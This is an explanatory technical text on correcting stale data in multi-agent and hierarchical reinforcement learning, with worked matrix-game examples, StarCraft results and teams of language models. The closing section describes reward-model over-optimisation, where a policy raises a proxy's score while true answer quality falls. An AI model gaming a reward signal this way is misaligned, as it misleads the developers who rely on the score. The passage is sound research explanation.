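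Foerster and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine and saw only the map around that marine. The reward was the damage done to the enemy, plus the team's health at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500.

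Plain replay beat training without replay in every case, even though the replayed data were partly false. Importance weights improved results only slightly, and only for feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps. Foerster and colleagues explain that once agents rarely act at random, most weights are close to zero and few transitions contribute much.

Another possible reason is that they weakened the correction to control its variance. They clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and then, for a team of n agents, took the (n − 1)th root. In the matrix game, the root has no effect. The clip changes the estimates to 3.3 for A and 4.0 for B, so B's lead shrinks from 2.8 to 0.7. With five marines, clipping and then taking the fourth root leaves weights between 0.32 and 1.19, which is a narrow range for data from very different teams.

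### Labelling data with its age

The other method leaves the weights alone and gives the network more information. An agent's value function would be stationary if its input included the teammates' policies, but these are neural networks with far too many parameters to use as input. Foerster and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to tell apart the policies that produced the data in its buffer, which follow a single path through training. A position on that path is enough. They therefore added a "fingerprint" to each observation O(s):

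O′(s) = {O(s), ε, e}

Here ε is the share of random actions at the time and e is the training iteration. In the matrix game, agent 1 could learn values of 8 and 1.2 for the old label and 2 and 4.8 for the new one, then act on the values for the new label.

The fingerprint greatly improved the feed-forward networks, and adding importance weights did not improve them further. Unlike weighting, the fingerprint lets the network use all the old data, for instance to learn which positions are dangerous whatever the teammates do. For the same starting position, the trained network predicted higher values at the low ε used late in training, when the team played better.

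Recurrent networks, which remember earlier steps, benefited less, and in the three-marine battles neither method helped them. These networks could already use the teammates' seemingly random movements to recognise data from early in training. A linear model could predict ε fairly well from the network's memory, even when the network had trained without a fingerprint.

A fingerprint works only if the network generalises well, because the label for the current team is always at the edge of the training data, and few examples have that label just after a teammate changes suddenly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends storing the training iteration, exploration rate or policy version with each transition.

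### One ratio for the whole team

Importance weights have been more useful when the data are only slightly old. Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended V-trace to teams in a method called MA-Trace. Many workers gather data in parallel while one learner updates the agents. For n agents with observations o_i, both of V-trace's capped weights become

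min(1, product over agents of π_i(a_i|o_i) / b_i(a_i|o_i))

With 30 workers, removing the weights made training unstable, and the agents did well only on the easiest StarCraft tasks. The gap between the weighted and unweighted versions grew with more workers. The exception was a task in which six units face 24 weaker ones near a narrow passage, where the unweighted version learned faster and reached a similar final result.

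This ablation shows that the weights correct for delay between workers and learner. Zawalski and colleagues leave open whether the weights also help with non-stationarity. The joint ratio includes the teammates' changes, but the cap can remove most of the correction when those changes are large. In the matrix game, a cap of 1 lowers the weight of 4 down to 1. The weighted rewards from the old data are then 2 for A and 1.2 for B, so the policy gradient makes agent 1 more likely to choose A, which is now the worse action.

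Without a cap, adding an agent raises the variance of the joint ratio just as adding a step does. If n agents choose their actions independently given the state, and each agent's ratio has variance v, the effective sample size is (1 + v)⁻ⁿ times the actual sample size. With v = 0.1 and ten agents, this fraction is 1.1⁻¹⁰, or 39%, for a single step. Multiplying the ratios over ten steps reduces it to 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰, or 0.007%.

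Nearly fresh data keep v, the variance of each agent's importance ratio, small. For a team of 27, the effective sample size per step would be only 8% of the batch at v = 0.1, but 97% at v = 0.001. MA-Trace, which trains on nearly fresh data, won a median of 99% of battles with 27 marines against 30.

Capping the joint ratio at 1, as Retrace does for one agent, also becomes cruder as teams grow. If ten agents each have a ratio of 0.9, the joint ratio is 0.35, and three such steps pass back only 4% of a later error. If each has a ratio of 1.1, the joint ratio is 2.6 and the cap cuts it to 1. In *Ensemble-MIX*, Danino and Shimkin (2025) object to Retrace for teams on similar grounds. They train the agents on a mixture of fresh and old data and lower the cap towards one half where several critics disagree. The lower cap limits noisy estimates, but it doesn't restore what the joint ratio has already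 cut.

### A separate weight for each agent

*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own advantage and weight. MAPPO, the common team version of PPO, gives every agent the same advantage, even if only one did something useful. Kim and colleagues instead calculate each agent's advantage by subtracting a baseline that averages over that agent's possible actions while keeping its teammates' actual actions fixed.

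Suppose agent 1 in the matrix game plays A half the time, agent 2 plays A 20% of the time, and both happen to play A. The average reward is 3.4, so the shared advantage is 10 − 3.4 = 6.6. For agent 1, the baseline given its teammate's choice is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and its advantage is 5. For agent 2, the baseline is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and its advantage is 8. Agent 2 gets more credit because its usual action would have lowered the reward.

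For old data, the method adds up later errors with weights, as V-trace does. Agent i's weight at each step is

c_i = λ · min(1, w_i · min(m, w_others))

Here w_i is the agent's own ratio, w_others is the product of its teammates' ratios, and the cap m is slightly above 1, so the teammates' ratios can lower the weight a lot but can barely raise it. The table compares this double cap, at λ = 1 and m = 1.05, with simpler choices. The last two columns give percentage win rates on two StarCraft tasks after 10 million steps.

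| Weight on later errors | Own ratio 0.5, teammates' 3 | Own ratio 0.9, teammates' 0.4 | 5 marines against 6 | 8 units against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 34.5 | 74.9 |
| Joint ratio, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| Own ratio, capped at 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 58.6 | 83.7 |
| Double cap | 0.525 | 0.36 | 93.7 | 87.3 |

The joint ratio can mask a change in an agent's own policy when its teammates' policies also change, while the agent's own ratio does not account for how much its teammates have changed since the data was collected. The double cap accounts for both kinds of change. It made a large difference in the marine battle but a small one in the other task.

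Without any data reuse, the same method won 8.8% and 6.1% of the battles, far less than with uncorrected reuse. In the battle of eight units against nine, most of the gain therefore came from having more data to learn from, although reuse also changes how often the learner trains on each sample.

The marine result depends heavily on m. The win rate was 95.2% at m = 1 and 93.1% at m = 1.1, but 39.4% at m = 1.15. A decline is expected, because with a very large m the formula becomes the capped joint ratio, which won 44.4%, but the drop is surprisingly sudden. A developer with a different team could not assume that m = 1.05 is safe.

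### Collecting data for future policies

Teammates' actions and rewards may also be unavailable for long periods, for instance because warehouse robots can exchange data only occasionally. Between exchanges, each agent must learn from old information. Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, reduce the resulting mismatch by predicting where the policies are heading. At each communication round, they extrapolate every agent's policy k updates ahead:

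predicted π(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(η · k · ℓ(a))

In this formula, η is the learning rate and ℓ(a) is the estimated average reward of action a against the current teammates. The team collects data with several such predicted policies in the same round. At update k, the agents reweight the data collected with the policy predicted for that update, instead of data from the policy they had at the last exchange.

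Suppose the agents predict that agent 2 will play A 30% of the time, and it actually plays A 20% of the time. The weights are 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 and 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and the effective share is 95%, compared with 31% for data from the original policy, which played A 80% of the time. The prediction need not be exact, because importance sampling corrects the remaining difference. A new round begins when the estimated reward of some action has changed too much since the last round, or when too many updates have passed.

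Xiong and Singh prove that in potential games, under some conditions on the gaps between actions, the method approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its action alone. A potential game has one function that tracks how an agent's reward changes when only that agent changes its action. Games with a shared reward are a special case. Halving the permitted distance from equilibrium requires about 1.7 times as many communication rounds and 6.7 times as many samples. An equilibrium may still be a poor outcome. In the matrix game, both agents playing B is an equilibrium that earns 6, although both playing A would earn 10.

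In a simulated game with three agents and ten actions each, ten communication rounds over 5,000 episodes worked as well as communicating after every episode. Ordinary importance sampling with the same ten rounds did worse. In a congestion game, where agents compete for shared resources, ordinary importance sampling was unstable and failed to converge, and leaving out the weights led to a worse solution. When agents communicated a tenth as often as usual, MAPPO with predicted policies learned more slowly but reached comparable final performance, while plain MAPPO failed. In the StarCraft tests, Xiong and Singh lengthened the interval between communications only after the win rate had passed 30%, so the method still needed frequent communication early on.

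### When a lower level changes

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides one agent into levels that learn together. A high-level policy might choose where a robot should go, while a low-level controller moves its legs. The high-level policy's action is then a goal, and the result depends on the controller. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that a stored high-level choice would produce different data if the agent repeated it with the current controller. The planner and the solver have the same problem.

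Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied two levels learning at once, using a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In their method, HIRO, the high-level policy sets a new goal at fixed intervals. The goal is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the low-level controller receives more reward the closer the robot gets to it.

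Suppose the high-level policy set the robot a goal of moving 5 metres east, but the untrained controller moved it only 2. Later, the controller can reliably move it 5 metres, but the buffer still contains the old transition and its reward. Training the high-level policy on that transition would teach it to associate the goal with a result that the goal no longer produces.

Nachum and colleagues first considered weighting the transition by the product of the controller's action ratios over the whole interval. This is unbiased, but its variance was too high to work well. HIRO changes the stored goal instead:

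1. The buffer keeps every low-level state and action in the interval, along with the original goal, the total reward and the final state.
2. When the learner draws this record, it considers ten candidate goals: the original one, the change the robot actually achieved, and eight random goals near that change.
3. For each candidate, it calculates what the current controller would do in the recorded states. The score is −½ · Σ ‖recorded action − current controller's action‖², which measures how likely the recorded actions would be under that goal.
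4. It replaces the original goal with the candidate that scores highest and trains the high-level policy on the result.

In the example, the new controller would probably make the recorded leg movements if given a goal of 2 metres. The relabelled transition then correctly shows that a goal of 2 metres leads to a movement of 2 metres. The recorded reward and final state remain valid because the leg movements produced them and the physics has not changed.

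Relabelling changes what a record contains, whereas reweighting changes how much it counts. Unlike fresh resampling, it doesn't require the robot to act again. It can be seen as a search for a goal that would give the record an importance weight of about 1, but such a goal may not exist. If the old controller stumbled in a way that the new one never would, even the best of ten candidate goals is a poor match, so the method remains biased. Relabelling also leaves the old mix of starting states unchanged.

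HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block aside, and 66% at one that required pushing a block into a chasm to make a bridge. Training without relabelling often went quite well but was clearly worse on the two block tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's relabelling method on an ant maze with a simpler one that always replaces the goal with the state the robot reached. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's did better.

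### Values for the original goal

Relabelling has another drawback, which *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) aims to remove. After the goal is relabelled from 5 metres to 2, the record trains the value of the 2-metre goal. The high-level policy still needs an estimate of what a 5-metre goal is worth with the new controller, but the record gives no direct information about that.

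HTB learns from single low-level steps. The physics determines the next state from the current state and leg movement, whatever the goal was. HTB can therefore estimate the return from making that movement, pursuing any chosen goal with the current controller for the remaining steps, and then letting the high-level policy choose again. The estimate must account for the number of steps left before the next decision, because the same state and goal can have different values just before and just after a new decision. Like one-step Q-learning, these updates need no importance sampling, but they rely on more predictions than Q-learning does. In practice, HTB combines them with longer returns that use relabelled goals, and gives the longer returns 95% of the weight.

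On the chasm task, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of attempts after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own run of HIRO. With five pairs of runs, the 95% interval for the improvement was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. Removing the one-step updates lowered HTB's success rate by 19.2 points. On the block-pushing task, HTB scored 14.0% and HIRO 0%, but the interval for the difference included zero. Liu and Jing's HIRO results are far below the 66% and 92% that Nachum and colleagues reported for the best policy found during training. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the one-step updates help in this implementation than that HTB outperforms a well-tuned HIRO.

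A developer can also avoid the mismatch by training the controller first and then freezing it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with 2 million steps of pre-training. This method beat HIRO on a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, which suggests that relabelling left some of the mismatch uncorrected. On the harder navigation tasks, freezing hurt performance because the robot needed new movements for parts of the environment that it reached only later in training.

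## Updating the modules of a team one at a time

A developer can let every agent learn, one at a time, instead of freezing some modules. A stage is a round in which each agent gets one update. An intermediate team is one in which only some agents have been updated in that stage.

When agents are updated in turn, the developer still has to choose what data each one learns from. Suppose the developer updates the planner first, and it now sends 70% of tasks by route B instead of 10%. Before updating the solver, the developer can collect fresh rollouts with the new planner and the old solver, or reuse the batch from the start of the stage, with or without correcting for the planner's change.

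### Objectives for the next agent

Let T_0 be the team at the start of a stage and T_i the team after i updates. Let w_i be agent i's new probability for an action divided by its old one. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares three schemes.

RPISA, which Dimitri Bertsekas proposed in 2021, collects new rollouts after every update. Agent i maximises the average of

w_i · A, with states, actions and the advantage A all from T_{i−1}

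Training agent i is an ordinary single-agent problem, because its teammates don't change while it learns. Any guarantee for the single-agent algorithm therefore still applies. A team of n agents needs n batches per stage. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, each agent learns from only 1/n of them.

HAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, uses one batch from T_0 for the whole stage. Agent i maximises the average of

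(w_i − 1) · w_1 · … · w_{i−1} · A, with states, actions and A from T_0

The product w_1 · … · w_{i−1} reweights the actions of the agents that have already changed. Subtracting 1 removes the credit for their updates without affecting agent i's gradient. In the matrix game from the previous section, the product takes the values 1/4 and 4, which correct agent 1's estimates after agent 2's update. But in longer tasks, HAPPO still uses the states the old team visited, and its advantages assume that all agents will later act as the old team did.

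A2PO, the method of Wang and colleagues, also uses one batch but corrects the advantages. Let W_t be the product of the updated agents' ratios at step t, and e_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) the usual one-step error. The corrected advantage is

A_t = e_t + Σ (γλ)^k · min(1, W_{t+1}) · … · min(1, W_{t+k}) · e_{t+k}, over all later steps

The weights are Retrace's, applied to the teammates that have already changed. The policy objective then multiplies A_t by w_i and W_t, and clips both weights. The clip on W_t is half as wide as PPO's. If PPO's limit is 0.2, W_t stays between 0.9 and 1.1. In the matrix game, agent 1 would then estimate 7.2 for A and 1.3 for B, which is the wrong order. A2PO therefore depends on the earlier agents having changed only a little. It also gives earlier agents a narrower clip, because their changes affect all the agents that follow. With three agents and a base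 limit of 0.2, the limits are 0.13, 0.17 and 0.2.

### What each scheme guarantees

All three schemes have a bound on the difference between the return that the objective predicts and the return that the updated team actually gets. Suppose no update changes an agent's policy by more than α in total variation in any state, and no advantage is larger than A_max. The bounds in Wang and colleagues' comparison then simplify to multiples of

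C = 4γ · A_max · α² / (1 − γ)²

| Scheme | Batches per stage | Largest error, in units of C | With three agents | Guarantee for each agent's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPISA | n | n | 3 | yes |
| A2PO | 1 | n(n + 1)/2, plus the correction error | 6, plus the correction error | yes |
| HAPPO | 1 | n² | 9 | no |

For A2PO, each agent's error is its own change multiplied by the sum of all changes so far, so if the changes are equal, the total error grows in proportion to 1 + 2 + … + n. HAPPO's bound covers only the stage as a whole. Wang and colleagues analysed a single HAPPO update and found an error term that depends only on the earlier agents' changes, so an agent can take a very small step and still have no guarantee that it isn't undoing a teammate's progress.

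The correction error in A2PO's bound is the largest difference between the corrected advantage and the true advantage for the intermediate team. Wang and colleagues argue that this error shrinks as the value function improves, and they cite the proof for Retrace. But that proof concerns action values, and A2PO uses state values. With state values, capping the ratios at 1 can leave a lasting error, as it can in V-trace.

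### A2PO against HAPPO and fresh rollouts

On nine StarCraft tasks, A2PO won 96.9% of battles on average, compared with 81.9% for HAPPO and 88.7% for MAPPO, which updates all agents simultaneously. Two tasks account for about three quarters of the gap between HAPPO and A2PO. HAPPO won 37.5% of battles on one and 51.6% on the other, while A2PO won 93.8% and 98.4%. On the remaining seven tasks, HAPPO averaged 92.6% and A2PO 97.1%.

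These battles are a weak test of updating separate modules because all the agents in a team shared one network, so an update for one changed the others too. For large teams, Wang and colleagues also updated agents in groups, dividing the 27 marines into three blocks that took turns. Their five-a-side football test is closer to a team of modules because each player had its own network. In that test, A2PO averaged 9.0 goals and completed 67% of its passes, while HAPPO averaged 2.7 goals and completed 49%.

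The correction itself seems to matter, since adding it to HAPPO improved it significantly, although A2PO remained better. Adding V-trace to methods that update all agents simultaneously did not improve them in general.

Wang and colleagues also found that A2PO matched or exceeded the final performance of RPISA, even though RPISA's advantages need no correction. They attribute this to each RPISA agent learning from a separate, smaller share of the data. The result shows that a corrected shared batch can be better than several small fresh ones, but not that corrected data are as good as the same amount of fresh data.

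A2PO took between 1.05 and 1.6 times as long to train as MAPPO. The extra updates add little to the training time when the simulator is slow, as in the football task, where MAPPO spent 94% of its training time collecting rollouts.

### Noise at the end of the queue

HAPPO's product of ratios gains a factor with each agent updated, so the agents updated last have the noisiest data. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) gives an example. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if at least half of them choose 1, and −1 otherwise. All agents start by choosing at random. Because they share one advantage estimate, they all learn to prefer 1, and their ratios grow together. The average squared weight for the m-th agent in the order is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2. For the 17th agent, this bound is 328, so the effective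 sample size is at most 0.3% of the batch.

In experiments that trained HAPPO on simulated robots with 8 and 17 agents, each controlling part of the body, the variance of the weighted advantage grew in a similar way. In the worst cases, it rose exponentially with an agent's place in the update order, and with 17 agents it reached about a million. HAPPO shuffles the order at every stage, which spreads the noise among the agents but does not reduce it.

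Le and Ta's remedy is to clip the product of the earlier agents' ratios, as A2PO does. They prove that the clipped method approaches a Nash equilibrium. In most environments, it did better than the methods they compared it with. An alternative is to let each agent see its predecessors' choices before it acts. This avoids the product of ratios, but the agents can no longer act independently.

### Teams that write to one another

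SAT, the method by Xie and colleagues that gave the earlier bound on state shifts, applies the fresh-rollout scheme to language models. A team of three 4-billion-parameter agents trained with SAT scored 3.9% higher on average than a single 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. SAT limits the KL divergence of each update in every possible state, but a developer cannot check from samples that the limit holds in all of them.

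Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, replace this with a limit on the average over the states the team visits. Their agents take turns adding messages to a shared text, and exactly one writes at a time. A stage works as follows:

1. The current intermediate team produces several rollouts for each prompt.
2. Each rollout gets one GRPO-style advantage for all its messages.
3. One agent trains on its own messages with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. Training stops when the average KL per message reaches a limit δ, normally 0.01 nats.
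4. The updated agent rejoins the team, and the process repeats with the next agent.

Turn-taking makes the limit practical. The silent agents do nothing under either the old or the new team, so in any state the whole team's policy changes exactly as much as the active agent's. Since KL adds up over the tokens of a message, the developer can estimate this change from logged probabilities.

### From n to n(n + 1)/2

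TeamTR's argument for fresh rollouts starts from the performance difference lemma. The gain from update i is an average over the states that T_i visits, but fresh rollouts come from T_{i−1}, which is one update behind. By Pinsker's inequality and the bound on state shifts, using the wrong states changes the result by at most

c · √δ, where c = √2 · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

Over a stage of n updates, the total penalty is n · c · √δ.

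With rollouts from the start of the stage, the states are one update behind for the first agent, two for the second and n for the last. The penalty is then

(1 + 2 + … + n) · c · √δ = n(n + 1)/2 · c · √δ

With n agents, reusing the first batch multiplies the penalty by (n + 1)/2, which is 2 for three agents and 4.5 for eight. The guaranteed improvement is the objective's predicted gain minus this penalty and an allowance for errors in the advantage estimates.

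The formula for old rollouts probably understates the problem because it assumes the intermediate team's advantages. The advantages in a batch reused from T_0 are stale too.

### What happened without fresh rollouts

Xie and colleagues tested the parts of TeamTR on a team of three 8-billion-parameter models, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 averaged over three training runs.

| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
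|---|---|
| Full method, KL limit 0.01 | 88.1 |
| KL limit 0.001 | 82.5 |
| New rollouts after every second update | 79.3 |
| KL limit 0.1 | 75.1 |
| No new rollouts within a stage, importance weights | 74.5 |
| No new rollouts within a stage, no weights | 71.1 |
| No KL limit | 68.3 |

Resampling added 17 points. This is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points), but the contest has only 30 problems. Resampling after every second update gave about half of this gain, and importance weights gave only a fifth.

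Removing the KL limit did at least as much damage as removing the fresh rollouts, which do not limit the size of the next update. The order of the agents hardly mattered. Accuracy was between 86.9% and 87.5% whether the order was fixed, reversed or random.

The benefit extended to tasks where the agents' tool calls change the shared state. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools to serve customers, the average success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.6% to 52.9%. A stricter measure, apparently the share of tasks solved on all four attempts, rose from 13.8% to 19.7%.

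### Larger teams

If old states cause the problem, it should get worse as teams grow. Xie and colleagues trained teams of two to eight 1.7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, using the same number of rollouts per stage for both methods. The gap in the table is the difference between the objective on rollouts from T_0 and the objective on rollouts from the intermediate team, summed over a stage.

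| Agents | Gap, reused rollouts | Gap, TeamTR | Accuracy, reused rollouts (%) | Accuracy, TeamTR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 75.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 71.2 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 66.3 | 87.2 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 58.7 | 87.9 |

With reused rollouts, adding agents made the team worse. The gap grew almost exactly in proportion to n(n − 1)/2, the number of ways to pair an earlier update with a later one, at about 0.07 per pair. This suggests that the shifts from successive updates added up, as the worst case assumes, instead of cancelling out. Xie and colleagues report that the gap grew as n to the power 1.94, but a power of about 2.3 fits the averages in the table better.

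TeamTR's much smaller gap is harder to explain, because the gap compares intermediate teams with T_0 and new rollouts do not stop a team from moving away from T_0. If every update had moved the team equally far, TeamTR's gap would also have grown with the number of pairs. Instead, the gap per pair fell from 0.03 with two agents to 0.005 with eight, so TeamTR's updates must have shifted the states less. In another test, sequential baselines that reused rollouts exceeded the KL limit substantially more often than TeamTR did. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from smaller steps rather than directly from fresher data.

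### Does the guarantee explain the results?

The penalties are upper limits on what a mismatch could cost, and the real cost may be far lower. The KL limit also restricts how much an update can gain. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so a policy at total variation distance x from it can have an average advantage of at most 2x · A_max. With a KL limit of δ, the predicted gain from one update is then at most √(2δ) · A_max / (1 − γ). The ratio of penalty to largest gain is

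(c · √δ) / (√(2δ) · A_max / (1 − γ)) = γ / (1 − γ)

This ratio exceeds 1 whenever γ is above one half, no matter how small the step is. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times the largest possible gain, so TeamTR's theorem cannot guarantee an improvement at the discount factors that developers normally use. Xie and colleagues advise using the computed bound as a diagnostic during training, not as a literal guarantee for each stage.

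The bound is so loose because it allows the average advantage in a state to be as large as A_max, although the KL limit keeps it much smaller. A2PO's bound takes this into account, which is why it depends on α² and not on α. If the KL limit of δ holds in every state, as SAT requires, then α is at most √(δ/2) and A2PO's penalty is

n(n + 1) · γ · δ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

plus the correction error. Without that error, and with δ = 0.01, it is lower than TeamTR's penalty for fresh rollouts in teams of up to 13 agents. For three agents it is only 28% as large, even though A2PO collects a single batch.

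The same refinement also improves the bound for fresh rollouts, so this comparison does not favour reusing data. RPISA's penalty becomes 2n · γ · δ · A_max / (1 − γ)², which is again smaller than A2PO's by a factor of (n + 1)/2. With the refined bound and δ = 0.01, an update on fresh rollouts can have a guaranteed gain if γ is below about 0.88, and smaller steps extend this range.

The theory gives good reason to expect trouble in large teams, and the measured gaps grow as it suggests. But the theory doesn't predict a 17-point loss for a team of three, and the evidence for that loss comes from the experiment.

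### What the fresh rollouts cost

Over 40 stages with three agents, TeamTR used 158.3 million tokens, 11% more than the 142.5 million used by the version with reused rollouts. The time per update rose by 12%, from 172 to 193 seconds.

These figures are surprisingly low, since collecting three batches per stage instead of one should add 200% more rollouts if the batches are the same size. The explanation seems to be that TeamTR's batches were smaller. Its 49,200 rollouts come to 410 per update, while the baseline's 44,300 come to about 1,100 per stage, which all three agents shared. Each fresh batch was therefore only about 37% as large as the shared one. TeamTR still did better, even though each of its agents learned from far fewer rollouts.

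Xie and colleagues also calculated the importance weights that would make rollouts from T_0 match those from the intermediate team. The table shows the results for a team of five.

| Agents already updated | Effective sample size, share of batch | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 92 |
| 2 | 17% | 338 |
| 3 | 8% | 1,247 |
| 4 | 4% | 4,582 |

Every update at least halves the effective sample size, so reweighting soon becomes impractical in a larger team. In a team of three, the effective sample size was 42% of the batch for the second agent and 18% for the third. With a batch of 1,100, that is about 465 and 200 effective rollouts, compared with 410 fresh ones. By this measure, the second agent lost nothing by reusing the old batch and the third lost about half its data. That loss seems too small to explain why importance weights scored 13.6 points below the full method.

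The weights are also oddly uneven for such small updates. After one update in the team of three, 2.1% of the old rollouts had weights above 10, which means the updated team would produce such rollouts more than 21% of the time. A change that large requires a KL divergence of at least 0.16 nats per rollout, or 16 messages from the updated agent at 0.01 nats each. Rollouts averaged about 3,200 tokens, so if all three agents wrote 16 messages, each message would average fewer than 70 tokens. That is very short for contest mathematics, so the updates probably moved the agents further than the stated limit suggests.

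### Why correction worked in one case and not the other

Wang and colleagues found that correcting one shared batch worked at least as well as collecting fresh ones, but in TeamTR's tests the correction did far worse. The amount of data does not explain the disagreement, because in both comparisons each update on fresh rollouts had roughly 1/n of the data in the shared batch.

Message length is one possible reason. A StarCraft agent chooses one action from a short list, whereas the weight of a message is the product of the ratios of many tokens. A strict limit on the KL of a whole message would keep its weight close to 1 at any length, because the variance of the weights depends on how much the policy changes in total. The uneven weights suggest that the updates exceeded such a limit, in which case length matters.

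The timing of the actions may matter more. In StarCraft, all agents act at every step, so the ratios at the current step capture much of what the teammates have changed. In a team that takes turns, the planner doesn't act during the solver's step, so its ratio there is 1. HAPPO's product would therefore correct nothing for the solver, which would still train on 90% route A tasks. A2PO's correction applies to later actions, so it could help the planner adjust to an updated solver, but not the reverse. Correcting the solver's data requires the state ratios, 1/3 and 7, which come from messages earlier in the rollout. TeamTR's weights include those messages but are very noisy because they multiply the ratios over the whole rollout.

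The methods also have different information. A2PO has a critic, so it can correct an advantage step by step with capped ratios. TeamTR has a single score per rollout and can only reweight the whole rollout. The results therefore don't show whether a critic and capped corrections would help a team of language models. COPC's gains suggest that they might, at least for changes in how the rest of a rollout is likely to go. A fair test would compare such a method with fresh rollouts while holding the total number of rollouts constant.

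### Replacing a module

Replacing an agent with a different model is a more abrupt change than updating it. In TeamTR's test, Xie and colleagues trained a team of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 20 stages. They then replaced the smallest model with Qwen3-8B and continued training to stage 40.

Before joining the team, the new model learned to imitate the old one on 500 contexts from the team's rollouts, until the average KL divergence between the two was below δ. A stronger model therefore starts out behaving like the weaker one it replaces and improves in later updates. Differences in format between the two generations of models were also removed. The table shows the results of adding these measures one at a time.

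| Measures so far | Immediate drop on AIME 2024 (points) | Accuracy at stage 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Separate reasoning blocks switched off | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Common format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Imitation of the old agent | 2.9 | 85.3 |

The format changes alone removed about two thirds of the immediate drop and produced more than two thirds of the final gain. Much of the shift after the swap therefore came from how the new model presented its messages, which a developer can fix without any training. Reweighting or replaying the old team's rollouts would not show how the teammates respond to an unfamiliar format.

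SAT's developers also tested replacements. Swapping two 8-billion-parameter agents into their team of three raised its combined score by 10.4%.

Both methods are presented as making modules "plug-and-play", but TeamTR's guarantee covers only the updates after a replacement, not the replacement itself, and it has the same weakness at high discount factors. The imitation step limits the change only on the 500 sampled contexts, so the new agent may behave differently in states that the team reaches later. Measuring the KL divergence also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Xie and colleagues confirmed that their two models did so on 1,000 sample texts, but models from different families often split text differently.

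## Reward models trained on an earlier policy's answers

In RLHF, a developer fine-tunes a language model on example answers, then has it write pairs of answers to many prompts. People choose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains to get high scores from the reward model, which usually stays fixed. Because the policy's output is the reward model's input, every policy update changes the answers that the reward model scores.

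Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer a to answer b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over the labelled pairs.

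Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the reward model is so simple that it can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If both answers are under 200 words in 90% of the labelled pairs and over 200 words in the other 10%, it learns "longer is better" and ranks 90% of the pairs correctly. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Once both answers are over 200 words in 70% of the policy's pairs, the reward model ranks only 30% of them correctly.

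Fresh rollouts do not solve this problem, because the labels are out of date. If the current policy has just written every answer in the batch, every importance weight is 1. The effective sample size, which was a warning sign of collapse from stale rollouts in Huang and colleagues' work, then stays at its maximum while the scores become less and less accurate.

### The rise and fall of true reward

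The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for human labels at every step. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of its answers.

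The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. It samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times that at the peak. For best-of-n, the KL divergence at that point is 4 times that at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula, the one for best-of-n, using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

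A proxy's score can also overstate gains in the true reward without any distribution shift. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by only half as much as the score. But it still rises, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, although they did not test this separately.

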